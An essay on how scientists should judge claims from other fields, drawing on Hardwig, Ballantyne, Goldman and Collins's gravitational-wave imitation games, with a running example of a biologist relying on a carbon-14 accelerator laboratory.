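# How scientists should weigh claims from outside their own field

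## Why scientists must judge claims from other fields

Scientists specialise, and each relies on far more results than one person could check. A geneticist uses methods from statisticians, and a climate scientist uses satellite readings from engineers. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, meaning dependence on others for knowledge, and since the 1980s they have argued over whether people who depend on others in this way really know what they claim to know. In practice, scientists have to decide how much weight to give a result from a field they never trained in, and how much to give an outsider's verdict on their own field.

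Suppose a biologist wants to find out whether the cells of some adult organ renew themselves. Nuclear bomb tests in the 1950s and early 1960s nearly doubled the amount of carbon-14, a rare radioactive form of carbon, in the air, and the level has fallen since. When a cell divides, its new DNA takes in carbon-14 at about the level then in the air, so the carbon-14 in that DNA shows roughly when the cell formed. The biologist can purify the DNA herself, but she then sends it to a physics laboratory, where an accelerator sorts the carbon atoms by mass and counts them. She gets back a ratio and an error bar. Her whole paper depends on that ratio, but she cannot tell whether the physicists subtracted the right background or whether stray carbon contaminated the sample in their laboratory.

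Her position is common. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) mentions neuroscientists, who should defer to the physicists who refine fMRI (a scan that tracks brain activity through blood flow), and a biologist who works within the theory of evolution without special expertise in it.

### Hardwig on depending on others

The best-known account of what entitles her to believe the number is in the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig starts from the usual view that a belief is reasonable when the believer has evidence for it, then describes a second way a belief can be reasonable. The physicist has evidence that the sample has a given ratio. The biologist has none, but she has good reasons to believe that the physicist has good reasons to believe it. Her reasons all concern the physicist, who trained for the work, has the equipment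 and did the measurement. Hardwig denies that they are evidence for the ratio, because the case for it is no stronger after she hears of the physicist's evidence than it was before. A chain of people who cite one another must therefore end in someone who checked the claim directly.

Hardwig then considers the weakest case for B, who has not done the inquiry, could not do it and perhaps could never learn to, cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig puts himself in this position on relativity, having lost a "desperate" struggle with freshman calculus. He still considers B's belief rational. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more that is relevant to a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If people needed their own evidence to believe something rationally, every advance in knowledge would make individuals less rational, which Hardwig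 finds paradoxical.

One could try to avoid relying on experts by learning enough to check their claims. Hardwig grants that a talented person might do this for any given expert. Nobody can do it for all of them, and anyone who tried would end up with beliefs he describes as "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Asking a second physicist about the first is sensible, but it means relying on the second physicist too.

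Researchers depend on one another inside their own fields too. Hardwig writes that they do not repeat each other's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. His main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of high-energy light produces charmed particles (short-lived particles that contain a heavy kind of quark). William Bugg, one of the 99, told him that the team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and accelerator improvements, and perhaps 50 more on collecting data. The team then split into five regional groups, which looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 charm events. One group of 40 people spent about 60 person-years on its third of the analysis.

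Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machine. Bugg also expected another team to find a considerably better technique within three years, so a physicist redoing the work alone would have finished long after the result stopped mattering.

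Hardwig offers two ways to describe this and leaves the choice to the reader. Either people can know things vicariously, without the evidence and perhaps without full understanding, or the community knows the result and no single member does. In a second paper, from 1991, he set the community answer aside and asked what lets scientists rely on one another's word. As *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) reconstructs the argument, a colleague's word gives a scientist good reasons only if the colleague is truthful, competent and conscientious, and the scientist often cannot establish that first-hand. Incentives do not make up for this, because cheats are caught too rarely and two researchers may deal with each other too seldom for retaliation to deter cheating. Hardwig also doubted that institutional safeguards reliably catch fraud. That leaves scientists relying on trust, including trust in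 one another's character.

Other philosophers find this too bleak. Their reply, as Miller and Freiman describe it in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, is that a scientist normally has indirect evidence, such as several reports of the same result, signs of a colleague's sincerity and competence, and the colleague's record of correct predictions. Field studies partly support this reply. Wagenknecht followed an interdisciplinary team and saw its members ask one another clarifying questions and judge the answers. Miller defends Hardwig with two cases in which a colleague announces a discovery. The colleague has good evidence in one case and defective evidence in the other, but the listener has the same grounds for trust in both. The listener gains knowledge only in the first case, so some of what justifies the belief must lie with the colleague. The cases show that indirect evidence cannot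 guarantee a good outcome. They do not settle how often it improves the odds, which is what the biologist would like to know.

In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) objects that Hardwig and his followers confuse trust with reliance. An epidemiologist who trusts a statistician's analysis acts and believes on the assumption that the statistician has good reasons for her conclusion, while one who merely relies on it assumes only that she can reach well-founded conclusions and is trying to. A lost hiker relies on a stranger in this sense when he follows her unsure directions but asks again when somebody else comes along. Machery concludes that scientists can collaborate without trust, which seems right. But justified reliance, as he describes it, still requires genuine signs of other people's competence and intentions, so scientists still depend on one another. The difference is in how they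 behave. For example, a biologist who merely relies on the accelerator laboratory will check its work by including an unlabelled sample of known age among the others.

Hardwig also argued that laypeople may raise objections but must give the expert the final say, even when an objection still seems good to them. His reason is that only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is any good. He makes exceptions for experts who have a stake in the outcome, lie, or cover for their peers, and when experts disagree, he says laypeople should suspend belief if they can. The rule fits a patient and a doctor, but two scientists from neighbouring fields are seldom so unequal. The biologist understands error bars, and she probably knows more than the physicist about how DNA picks up contamination.

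### Fields, specialists and hybridized questions

How far scientists can judge claims from another field depends on what its specialists have that they lack. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) identifies a field by its questions. In this report, "field" also covers the evidence and skills needed to answer them. A field may be much narrower than a discipline, such as carbon-14 counting in tiny samples. Fields can also overlap, as biochemistry and molecular biology do when they share questions.

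A specialist (Ballantyne's word is "expert") has enough of the field's evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. An outsider, even a very distinguished scientist, lacks at least one of these. Which one is missing matters. A statistician who turns to epidemiology may have most of the skills but few of the facts, and can read up. A biologist who has read twenty papers on accelerators has a good deal of the evidence but little idea how to weigh it.

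A person can have the right answers without being a specialist. In *Experts*, Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can ask a close friend, a world-famous mathematician, any question and get an answer. Max's mathematical beliefs are almost always true, but he could not have worked out any of the hard ones himself. A specialist also doesn't have to be right. Ballantyne counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. Expertise also depends on the period. Grundmann remarks that Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in antiquity but would not be one today. The phrenologist Franz Gall was never an expert, because nobody can competently read character from the shape of a skull.

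Deference means adopting a specialist's opinion, or moving towards it, because it is the specialist's. Philosophers disagree over whether deference should come in degrees. Grundmann holds that laypeople should treat an expert as an authority and defer whatever other reasons they have, while Jennifer Lackey regards experts as advisers whose word carries a lot of weight.

Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago, which killed all the dinosaurs except the birds. Palaeontologists can say which species vanished and when. Geologists read the rock layers, and climatologists and oceanographers work out how the air and the sea would have responded to a given shock. The leading answer, an asteroid impact, came from a team that included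 a physicist. Even a palaeontologist who knows the fossils thoroughly is an outsider to the climate modelling. A question can be hybridized even if only one field works on it, and those researchers may not notice that they are missing anything.

The biologist's question about renewing cells is also hybridized. She cannot answer it without physics, so she cannot keep to her own field. To use the physics, she must either take a view on a measurement she cannot check or commit what Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing, which means judging confidently without the necessary evidence or skills.

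### Two tasks and two ways to get them wrong

The physicist may also have to assess a claim from the biologist. Suppose she writes to the laboratory to say that its background correction is wrong. When she assesses the carbon-14 result, she cannot weigh most of the evidence, so she has to go by who made the measurement, whether other laboratories get the same value, and which controls the physicists ran. He can weigh the evidence for her claim directly. His difficulty is deciding whether the letter is worth an afternoon, and reading it fairly when the writer has got the terminology wrong.

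Scientists can trust too much, even within their own laboratories. Machery cites a senior scientist's account of how she stopped reviewing a postdoctoral researcher's original data after he produced some exciting early results. She wanted to believe the findings, and she was promoting them to others before she discovered that he had made the data up. Outsiders' claims can do harm on a larger scale, because bystanders act on them and specialists have to spend time and money refuting them, as happened when the chemist Linus Pauling promoted vitamin C as a treatment for cancer.

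Trusting too little is harder to notice than trusting too much, because the harm is mostly work that never gets done. A biologist who refuses every number she cannot check never does the cell study, and Hardwig thinks nobody could reach the research front in physics or psychology that way. Distrust can also be lazy. Ballantyne has lost count of the philosophers from other subfields who have told him that a well-known problem in his own was a complete waste of time. Prejudice can cause distrust too. Miller and Freiman cite Rolin's argument that sexist bias leads researchers to discount women's results, and that where the bias is systematic it skews what the whole community accepts. A physicist who throws away every letter from a biologist saves time, but occasionally misses a correct objection that nobody in physics was in a position to make.

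Whether it is worse to give a claim too much credit or too little depends on the consequences of being wrong, and fields weigh these errors differently. Miller and Freiman describe Wilholt's account, in which a field's standards are shared conventions that trade off the reliability of positive results, the reliability of negative results, and how often studies give a definite answer. A neighbouring field may make a different trade-off, so an outsider who does not know its conventions can give its results too much or too little credit even when no one has behaved badly.

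### Prior probability and likelihood ratio

Trust in a claim comes in degrees, which can be expressed as probabilities. The prior probability is the probability one gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. In an invented example, the biologist gives cell renewal a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. She thinks the laboratory would report a result like this one 80% of the time if the cells renew, and 10% of the time if they do not, because a faulty measurement can mimic renewal. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the updated odds are 8 to 4, which is a probability of about 67%.

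A specialist's word can go into the same calculation. It should raise the listener's probability for p by an amount that depends on how much likelier the specialist is to assert p when p is true than when it is false. If the physicist would have sent back the same ratio whatever was in the tube, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the biologist should stay at 20%. This is compatible with Hardwig's denial that B's reasons count as evidence for p, because he was thinking of the case for p that specialists could lay out, which does not grow when one more person hears about it.

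## Deciding whether you can judge the claim yourself

Before the biologist writes to the accelerator laboratory about its background correction, she should ask whether she can judge it. Ballantyne works through that question step by step in his paper on trespassing, and several later writers have argued that his answer is too strict.

### When to lose confidence

Ballantyne doesn't object to scientists looking into questions from other fields, but he does object to confident answers. The biologist can read about accelerators, ask the physicists questions and form hunches. She goes wrong only when she becomes sure of an answer she has no reliable way of reaching.

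His argument starts from hybridized questions, where a specialist in one field may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. On accelerators the biologist lacks both. Suppose she believes the correction is wrong, but realises that judging it takes a physicist's evidence and skills, and knows she lacks them. Then she has formed her belief without some of what the question requires. That is an unreliable way to form beliefs, so she has a reason to be less confident.

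This reason concerns how she arrived at her belief, not carbon-14, and it leaves open whether the belief is true. Philosophers call such reasons higher-order evidence. The correction may well be wrong, but if it is, she is right only by luck.

Not knowing another field's methods doesn't by itself create the problem. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic who knows of two reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes several hours. If the quick test shows no fault, the mechanic can skip the long one without knowing what its result would have been. The biologist cannot reason like this, because she already knows that her own field's methods are not enough to answer the question.

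Ballantyne's principle is that specialists in one field have reason to lower their confidence in a claim they accept if they recognise that they lack another field's evidence about it or the skills to weigh that evidence. The exception is when they have reason to accept a defence, meaning a fact showing that they broke no rule of good judgment in believing the claim.

He leaves open how far confidence should fall, but likelihood ratios give a way to think about it. The biologist has read the laboratory's methods and finds the case against the correction convincing. Suppose she started out thinking that one correction in 20 is wrong, and that as an outsider she would find the case convincing 60% of the time when the correction is wrong and 50% of the time when it is fine. Her likelihood ratio is then 1.2, and her probability that the correction is wrong should rise from 5% to about 6%. A physicist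 who would find the case convincing 60% of the time when the correction is wrong, but only 6% of the time when it is fine, has a ratio of 10 and should go from 5% to about 34%. The two may feel equally sure. Trespassing is a problem because the outsider's ratio is much closer to 1 than it seems to her.

### Two defences that rarely work

One defence of judging a claim outside your field is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, which is sometimes plainly true. Ballantyne dismisses astrology, although astrologers know things about it that he does not, because he thinks their methods cannot establish their claims. A scientist could likewise dismiss a field whose work assumes that a known law of nature is false. The defence would also hold if the evidence the scientist doesn't know about could only support what they already believe, but on most disputed questions the evidence points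 in several directions.

An outsider will find it hard to establish that a field is worthless and that the defence therefore applies. She can ask people who know the field, but then she is relying on specialists after all, or she can learn it well enough to see for herself, but then she is no longer an outsider. Usually she forms an impression from a distance, which is much easier than judging reliably whether the field is degenerate. Ballantyne suspects that a conversation with the field's researchers would often reveal the critic's ignorance.

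The trespasser might instead claim to have conclusive evidence from her own field. If the biologist has a proof that the correction is wrong, she needs to explain whether the dispute continues because nobody else has seen the proof or because it did not persuade those who have. She may have a good explanation, such as having discovered last week that one of her own chemicals was contaminated. But long-running disputes between fields seldom have a conclusive argument that nobody has used, so a researcher who seems to have one should suspect that it is weaker than it looks.

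### Do skills carry over?

Ballantyne expects that trespassers will most often defend themselves by saying that their skills transfer. Richard Dawkins, a biologist who writes against religion, could not see what expertise philosophers of religion might have that scientists lack. Many scientists probably feel something similar about fields softer than their own. Even if they are right about the skills, they still lack the evidence they need to judge the other field's claims.

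Psychologists have studied transfer for over a century. In 1908 Charles Judd ran an experiment on hitting targets under water, and in 1941 Hendrickson and Schroeder repeated it with boys at a Cincinnati elementary school, who shot at a small submerged target with a BB gun. Light bends at the surface of water, so a boy who aimed straight at where the target appeared to be was almost certain to miss. The researchers randomly divided the boys into two groups, explained refraction to one, and told the other only to hit the target. When they then changed the target's depth, the boys who knew about refraction needed fewer shots to hit it.

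The boys could carry a principle over to a new task, but the new task was very similar to the old one, with the same gun, the same purpose and little time in between. Psychologists call this near transfer. The evidence for far transfer, where the subject, the setting or the purpose also changes, is much weaker. In one study, people who solved a puzzle set in medicine failed to solve the same puzzle retold as a problem in warfare. Brazilian children who could work out prices while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not do similar sums with pencil and paper at school.

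A study of historians comes closest to the position of a scientist reading outside her speciality. In 1991 the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave fragmentary, inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington, in the American Revolution, to high school seniors and to historians, only some of whom specialised in American history. All the historians asked who had written each document and what the writer wanted, while the students interpreted the documents in terms of their own lives. The specialists in American history did best, but the other historians did better than the students, so skill at weighing sources partly carried over to a neighbouring speciality.

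People can also apply a skill where it doesn't fit. Researchers slipped this question in among ordinary mathematics problems for middle school students: a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? About three quarters of the students gave a number. One who answered 36 said it was easy because he only had to add. A scientist can make the same mistake by running a favourite method on another field's data. The method will produce a number even if it doesn't suit the data.

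On the third defence, Ballantyne concludes that trespassers usually have no track record in the new field, so they cannot know whether their skills work there. If a classical pianist says he can play bebop without having studied it, the sensible response is to ask him to play. Ballantyne also concludes that general skills need local knowledge. Anyone can decide to consider alternative explanations, but only someone who knows accelerators will think of the right ones.

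He allows an exception where the outsider already knows that two problems have the same underlying structure. This covers a lot of ordinary science. A biologist who understands regression can see that an epidemiologist has fitted one badly, because the mathematics is the same in both fields. But she may not know which variables the epidemiologist should have adjusted for.

### Feeling like an expert

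Trespassers seldom notice what they are doing. Ballantyne explains this by the Dunning-Kruger effect, named after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, who argued in a 1999 paper that people who know little about a subject also tend not to know how little they know. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, sides with critics who regard the effect as largely a statistical artefact. If people at every level guess that they are near average, the worst performers will look overconfident and the best will look too modest, even if the worst are no worse than others at judging their own ability.

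Other experiments support Ballantyne's point without this problem. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) tested whether people would claim to know about things that do not exist. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity", and the researchers had made up the other three: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to say they knew the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

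Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, says the paper reports five studies with 570 participants. The pattern also appeared in biology, philosophy and literature, and it held after the researchers controlled for people's overall confidence in their knowledge. To check whether people were just showing off, the researchers warned some participants that the list contained fakes. The warning made them more cautious, but those who thought themselves expert still claimed to know more of the fakes than the others.

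The last experiment is the most useful here, because the researchers changed how expert people felt. They gave some participants an easy quiz about famous American cities, others a hard quiz about obscure places, and a third group no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography, and they were more likely to claim knowledge of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, regression towards the average cannot explain the difference.

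Fradera's title refers to experts, but the 2015 experiments mostly concern people who feel expert. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, later separated real expertise from the feeling of it by pooling 17 of their own studies. People who really knew more about a topic were modestly less likely to claim false knowledge of it, while people who felt they knew more were more likely to. A scientist reading in a neighboring field may well have the confidence without the knowledge, since she is used to being right about technical matters.

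A little training in a field can make people overestimate what they know about it. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, researchers compared students who had just taken an introductory finance class with students from another class. The finance students claimed more familiarity with invented finance terms and were more confident that they could answer questions about them, even when the researchers offered incentives. The same happened with a class in psychology and law. Dunning, quoted in INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do*, thinks such students may become less willing to defer to experts. That is a reasonable guess, and it would also apply to a physicist who has just finished a good immunology textbook.

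Recognising a fake term is a much smaller task than judging a paper, and none of these experiments tested working scientists on claims from a neighbouring field. But they do show that a feeling of familiarity is poor evidence of knowledge.

### Is this too strict?

Some philosophers think that Ballantyne treats fields as more separate than they are. Fields overlap, and training in one usually brings some competence in the fields around it. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, and the haematologist in charge of the patient's care turns it down because the patient cannot get the nutrition that a transplant requires. She has overruled a cancer specialist about a cancer treatment, but nobody would accuse her of trespassing. On this view, scientists should welcome judgments from people in neighbouring fields and be more suspicious of those from more distant ones.

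The example is convincing, but it doesn't seem to be a counterexample. Whether this patient can absorb enough food is not a question about cancer, and the haematologist has the evidence to settle it. The reply does improve on the crude question of whether a claim belongs to a scientist's field. She should ask instead whether it falls in the part of the other field that her own training covers. A neurosurgeon can correct a palliative care trainee's dose of painkiller, because both of them learned how to calculate doses. But people can misjudge the size of the overlap. Mars suggests that a shared vocabulary makes this likely, because familiar words can hide different causes, though the paper is theoretical and reports no new data.

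The blogger Noah Smith makes a more basic objection in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, arguing that Ballantyne considers the drawbacks of trespassing but ignores its benefits. The mathematician John von Neumann did important work in economics, and the brewer Gosset did the same in statistics. Smith also cites business researchers who asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group was better at finding novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own.

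Much of this is compatible with Ballantyne, who wants people to investigate other fields and asks them only to hold off on confident answers. The safety gear study measured whether ideas were new, and outsiders who are good at having new ideas may be bad at telling which ones work. A list of successful trespassers is weak evidence without a count of the unsuccessful ones. Still, Smith has a point about motivation. Von Neumann might not have bothered with economics if he had expected to be wrong about it, and a field could miss some good ideas if all outsiders were properly modest.

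Smith also asks who decides where a field's boundaries are. In practice, he says, experts are people who accept one another as experts, and such a group can hold authority over a subject without deserving it, which he calls squatting. His main example is a school of macroeconomists who cited and promoted one another for decades while, in his view, their models bore little resemblance to reality. Dawkins is another hard case, since he has written about religion for so long that it is unclear why he should still count as an outsider.

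Ballantyne has a partial answer, because he defines a field by its questions. A group that lacks the evidence and skills a question needs has no expertise on it, however many professorships it holds or journals it runs. Outsiders will find this test hard to apply, since they usually have to learn from the group itself what the question needs. But Smith also says that scholars in adjacent fields did most to expose the two groups he criticises, the macroeconomists and the string theorists. If he is right, the people best placed to say that a field has gone bad are researchers in neighbouring fields, who already have many of its skills.

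Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, take a position between these. They agree that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised, but argue that a justified trespasser must also know how to defer and to whom. By deferring they mean taking the specialists' views and the shape of their debates very seriously and being careful about dissent, not necessarily adopting the specialists' opinion. They call this sense of where the limits lie "the guardrails". It is mostly know-how gained through long experience in a field, and trespassers almost never have it.

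This seems the strongest of the replies, and it makes Ballantyne's conclusion harder to avoid. A clever outsider can read the papers and may already know the statistics. She will find it much harder to learn that everyone in the field raised and answered a certain objection 20 years ago, or that nobody there believes a certain result.

Specialists may sometimes have no reliable guidance to offer either. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that people outside epidemiology, including experts in other subjects, normally meet their obligations on scientific questions almost entirely by deferring to specialists, but that the coronavirus was different. Judging for themselves, which would be irresponsible on vaccination, might have been obligatory on the new virus. A new problem could be an exception because specialists have had little time to build up the evidence that outsiders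 lack. But an outsider can easily persuade herself that her problem is one of the new ones.

### Speaking a field's language

The sociologist Harry Collins has probably come as close as anyone to acquiring this know-how from outside. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists, and went to nearly every conference they held. He could not do a calculation, build apparatus or contribute to a paper, but he could discuss gravitational-wave physics competently over lunch.

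Collins and his colleague Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its research. They call the ability to do the research "contributory expertise". In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), Collins, Evans and colleagues say that peer review, review committees and interdisciplinary projects all depend on interactional expertise.

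To test it, they used the imitation game, the game behind the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from written answers who is pretending. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions. Collins answered them, and so did another physicist from the field. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists read both sets, knowing that one was Collins's, and had to say which. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

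UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that Collins had fooled the judges. He objects to that reading because he understood the questions and answered them from what he knew.

The result is impressive and shows that someone can learn to discuss a field's problems as its specialists do without ever practising it. But the test involved only one unusually dedicated outsider, one physicist for comparison and seven questions, and it didn't ask Collins to find a mistake in a manuscript. Noticing that a team has underestimated its detector's noise is different from explaining why the detector is noisy at low frequencies, because it often requires redoing a calculation, which Collins could not do.

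Collins later ran a bigger test, partly to see whether his knowledge had faded after some years of less contact. In the test, described in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), eight new questions were answered by Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing who had written it, so the highest possible total was 32. The table gives the average totals.

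| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 physicists from other specialities | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 18 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
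| Collins | 25 | 18 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

Collins did almost as well as the specialists when the specialists did the marking. The astronomers did surprisingly badly. They worked down the corridor from gravitational-wave physicists, and the best of them had learned about the subject from seminars, popular articles, and papers read for peer review and policy committees. Yet as a group they scored about the same as the social scientists, a little over 2 points per answer, where 2 meant "unconvincing". With three people and eight questions, this is a small piece of evidence, but it bears directly on the idea that expertise in one field gives someone authority in a neighbouring one. It also casts doubt on whether reviewing a field's papers from time to time is enough to become fluent in it.

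The marks from the two physicists in other specialities matter even more for anyone who wants to judge papers. The one who worked on theoretical optics gave the real specialists 25 points and everyone else 18 or 19. The particle physicist, despite years of training in physics, could not tell a specialist's answer from a sociologist's and gave everyone between 17 and 19, marks that Collins describes as close to random.

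Collins's own marking shows how fluency in a field can go out of date. One question was why a future detector would sit underground. Collins believed the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity caused by the wind moving air around, and he thought the physicists had the answer wrong. His answer had been the accepted view about ten years earlier, when he was in constant contact with the field. Physicists had since found that effect to be small, and they now worried about gravity from tiny ripples in the ground. Collins had no sense of having missed anything, and he learned that he was out of date only after many inquiries.

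Another kind of knowledge, of which papers specialists take seriously, faded faster. In 1996 Joseph Weber, whose claim to have detected gravitational waves had caused a controversy that peaked in 1972, published a paper linking his old signals to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that he himself was the only person who had read it. Weber had so little credibility by then that specialists treated the article as a "non-paper", although to an outsider it looked like a contender for a Nobel Prize. In 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server.

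This is an example of the guardrail problem. Nothing in the text of Weber's paper would have warned a careful reader from another field, because the warning came from what specialists knew about Weber. Collins calls the ability to judge claims using this kind of knowledge domain-specific discrimination, and says that it takes years to acquire. By the time physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, he had largely lost it for newer members of the field. He saved 104 emails sent by 45 people in the first two days after the signal, and he knew only about 20 of the senders. He could follow the physics in the other emails, but he could not tell how seriously to take it.

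### Questions to ask before judging

Before judging a claim from another field, a scientist can ask herself the following questions. A bad answer to any of them is enough reason for her not to judge the claim.

1. **What would a specialist look at to answer this, and which of those things do I lack?** Stop if you cannot list them, or if something missing from your side could reverse your answer.
2. **If I think that the field has nothing useful to say, how do I know?** Stop if you worked it out from a distance, without talking to anybody who knows the field well.
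3. **If I think that my own evidence settles the matter, why haven't the specialists accepted it?** Stop if you have no explanation, or if your explanation is that they are all fools.
4. **When was I last right about a question like this in this field, and who checked?** Stop if nobody ever has. Success in your own field doesn't count, unless you know that the problem has the same structure there.
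5. **Which papers and people do the specialists here ignore, and why?** Stop if you don't know.
6. **How old is my knowledge?** Stop if you learned the subject years ago and have not talked to its researchers since.

The biologist who doubts the background correction does badly on these tests. She can't list what goes into the correction, has no record of judging accelerator measurements, and doesn't know which laboratories other physicists distrust, so she should not conclude that the correction is wrong.

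She doesn't have to drop the subject, though. Ballantyne points out that specialists can avoid trespassing by answering a narrower question or making a conditional claim. The biologist knows that the chemicals she uses to extract DNA contain carbon, some of which may end up in her samples. So she can say that if the laboratory measured its background on a sample that never went through her extraction, its correction leaves out that carbon. The physicists can settle whether the laboratory did that, and the rest of the claim is within her field. This would be a much better letter than one saying that the correction is wrong.

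She could also learn the physics properly. Al Mele, a philosopher of action, did something like this when neuroscientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. He learned enough of their science to judge what it meant for the philosophical debate. Few people have time for that, and it is quicker to try out the idea on a physicist. If it sounds right to him, she has better grounds for believing it than she had alone. Ballantyne compares this to an easement, the legal right to cross someone else's land. But she has to pick the physicist, and Levy argues that an outsider who weighs up experts in this way is already close to trespassing.

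## Choosing which specialists to believe

Suppose the biologist is worried about the background correction and asks a physicist, who tells her it is fine. She then asks a physicist at a different laboratory, who thinks it is too small. Both run accelerators and publish on tiny samples. She cannot work through the physics herself, so she has to compare the physicists.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, calls the problem of choosing between rival experts the novice/2-expert problem. A scientist judging a colleague in her own field can check how often the colleague agrees with her own opinions. Goldman's novice either has no opinions on the subject or does not trust them enough for this purpose. Hardwig described such a person's reliance on experts as blind, but Goldman thinks the novice can often do better, because she may have grounds for thinking that one expert's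 reasons are stronger without having either expert's reasons herself. He suggests five sources of evidence: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, how people able to judge expertise rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

Outsiders can check some of what an expert says. Goldman calls a statement exoteric if an outsider can find out whether it is true, and esoteric if not. Most statements in an argument about background correction are esoteric, and an outsider also cannot tell how strongly they support the conclusion. So Goldman does not expect the argument itself to settle much for a novice, but how each side responds to the other may help. If the defender of the correction rebuts every point the critic makes, and the critic rebuts none of the defender's, the biologist has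 some reason to think the defender knows more.

Scientists are well placed to use this test because they often argue in print. The biologist can look up whether the critic published a comment on the method and whether the laboratory answered it. Writing also reduces the advantage of smooth speakers. As Goldman says, skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. But the biologist still can't tell a good rebuttal from one that only looks good, just as the particle physicist in Collins's test couldn't pick out the real specialists. How the two sides argue therefore deserves little weight unless one of them has stopped answering.

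Asking more physicists helps only if they are not all repeating the same person. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners award a doctorate when the student has mastered the methods and facts that they consider fundamental, so credentialed students share their examiners' mistakes as well as their knowledge. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their credentials.

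Degrees rarely help in choosing between two working specialists. The biologist would learn more by asking someone close to the field, such as a geologist who has sent samples to both laboratories, which of the two he would use and why. People close to a field may know things that nobody publishes, like the low opinion that gravitational-wave physicists had of Weber's later papers. But they have to be closer to it than the astronomers in Collins's test were.

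Specialists' interests are easier for an outsider to look up. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may mostly pay for analyses of drugs they expect to do well, so the gap does not prove that anyone cheated. Either way, a favourable analysis paid for by a company is weak evidence for the drug, because company-funded analyses are rarely unfavourable.

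A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to see. Goldman suggests that researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually overstate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. Asking another specialist in the same field would not reveal this, because they would have the same habit.

### Track records and the eclipse of 2130

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence. Judging whether the expert's past answers were right seems to require expertise that a novice lacks, but Goldman replies that the same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether that was true, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe that day will be able to tell. If someone makes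 many predictions like this and they keep coming true, outsiders can conclude that she has a way of knowing that they lack, even if they have no idea what it is.

Outsiders can also judge a repair by its result. Someone who doesn't know how to fix an air conditioner can see that it runs again. Success is unlikely to be luck when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the medicine that works. Once outsiders have confirmed a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts trained or recommend.

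The biologist can run a test of this kind by sending her unlabelled samples of known age to both laboratories. She needs no physics to see which comes closer to the true ages. Her case is unusually favourable, though, because a laboratory measures thousands of samples, while a specialist on mass extinctions may never make a prediction that an outsider can check. The test also has to match the question, since a laboratory that does well on large samples may still use the wrong correction for tiny ones.

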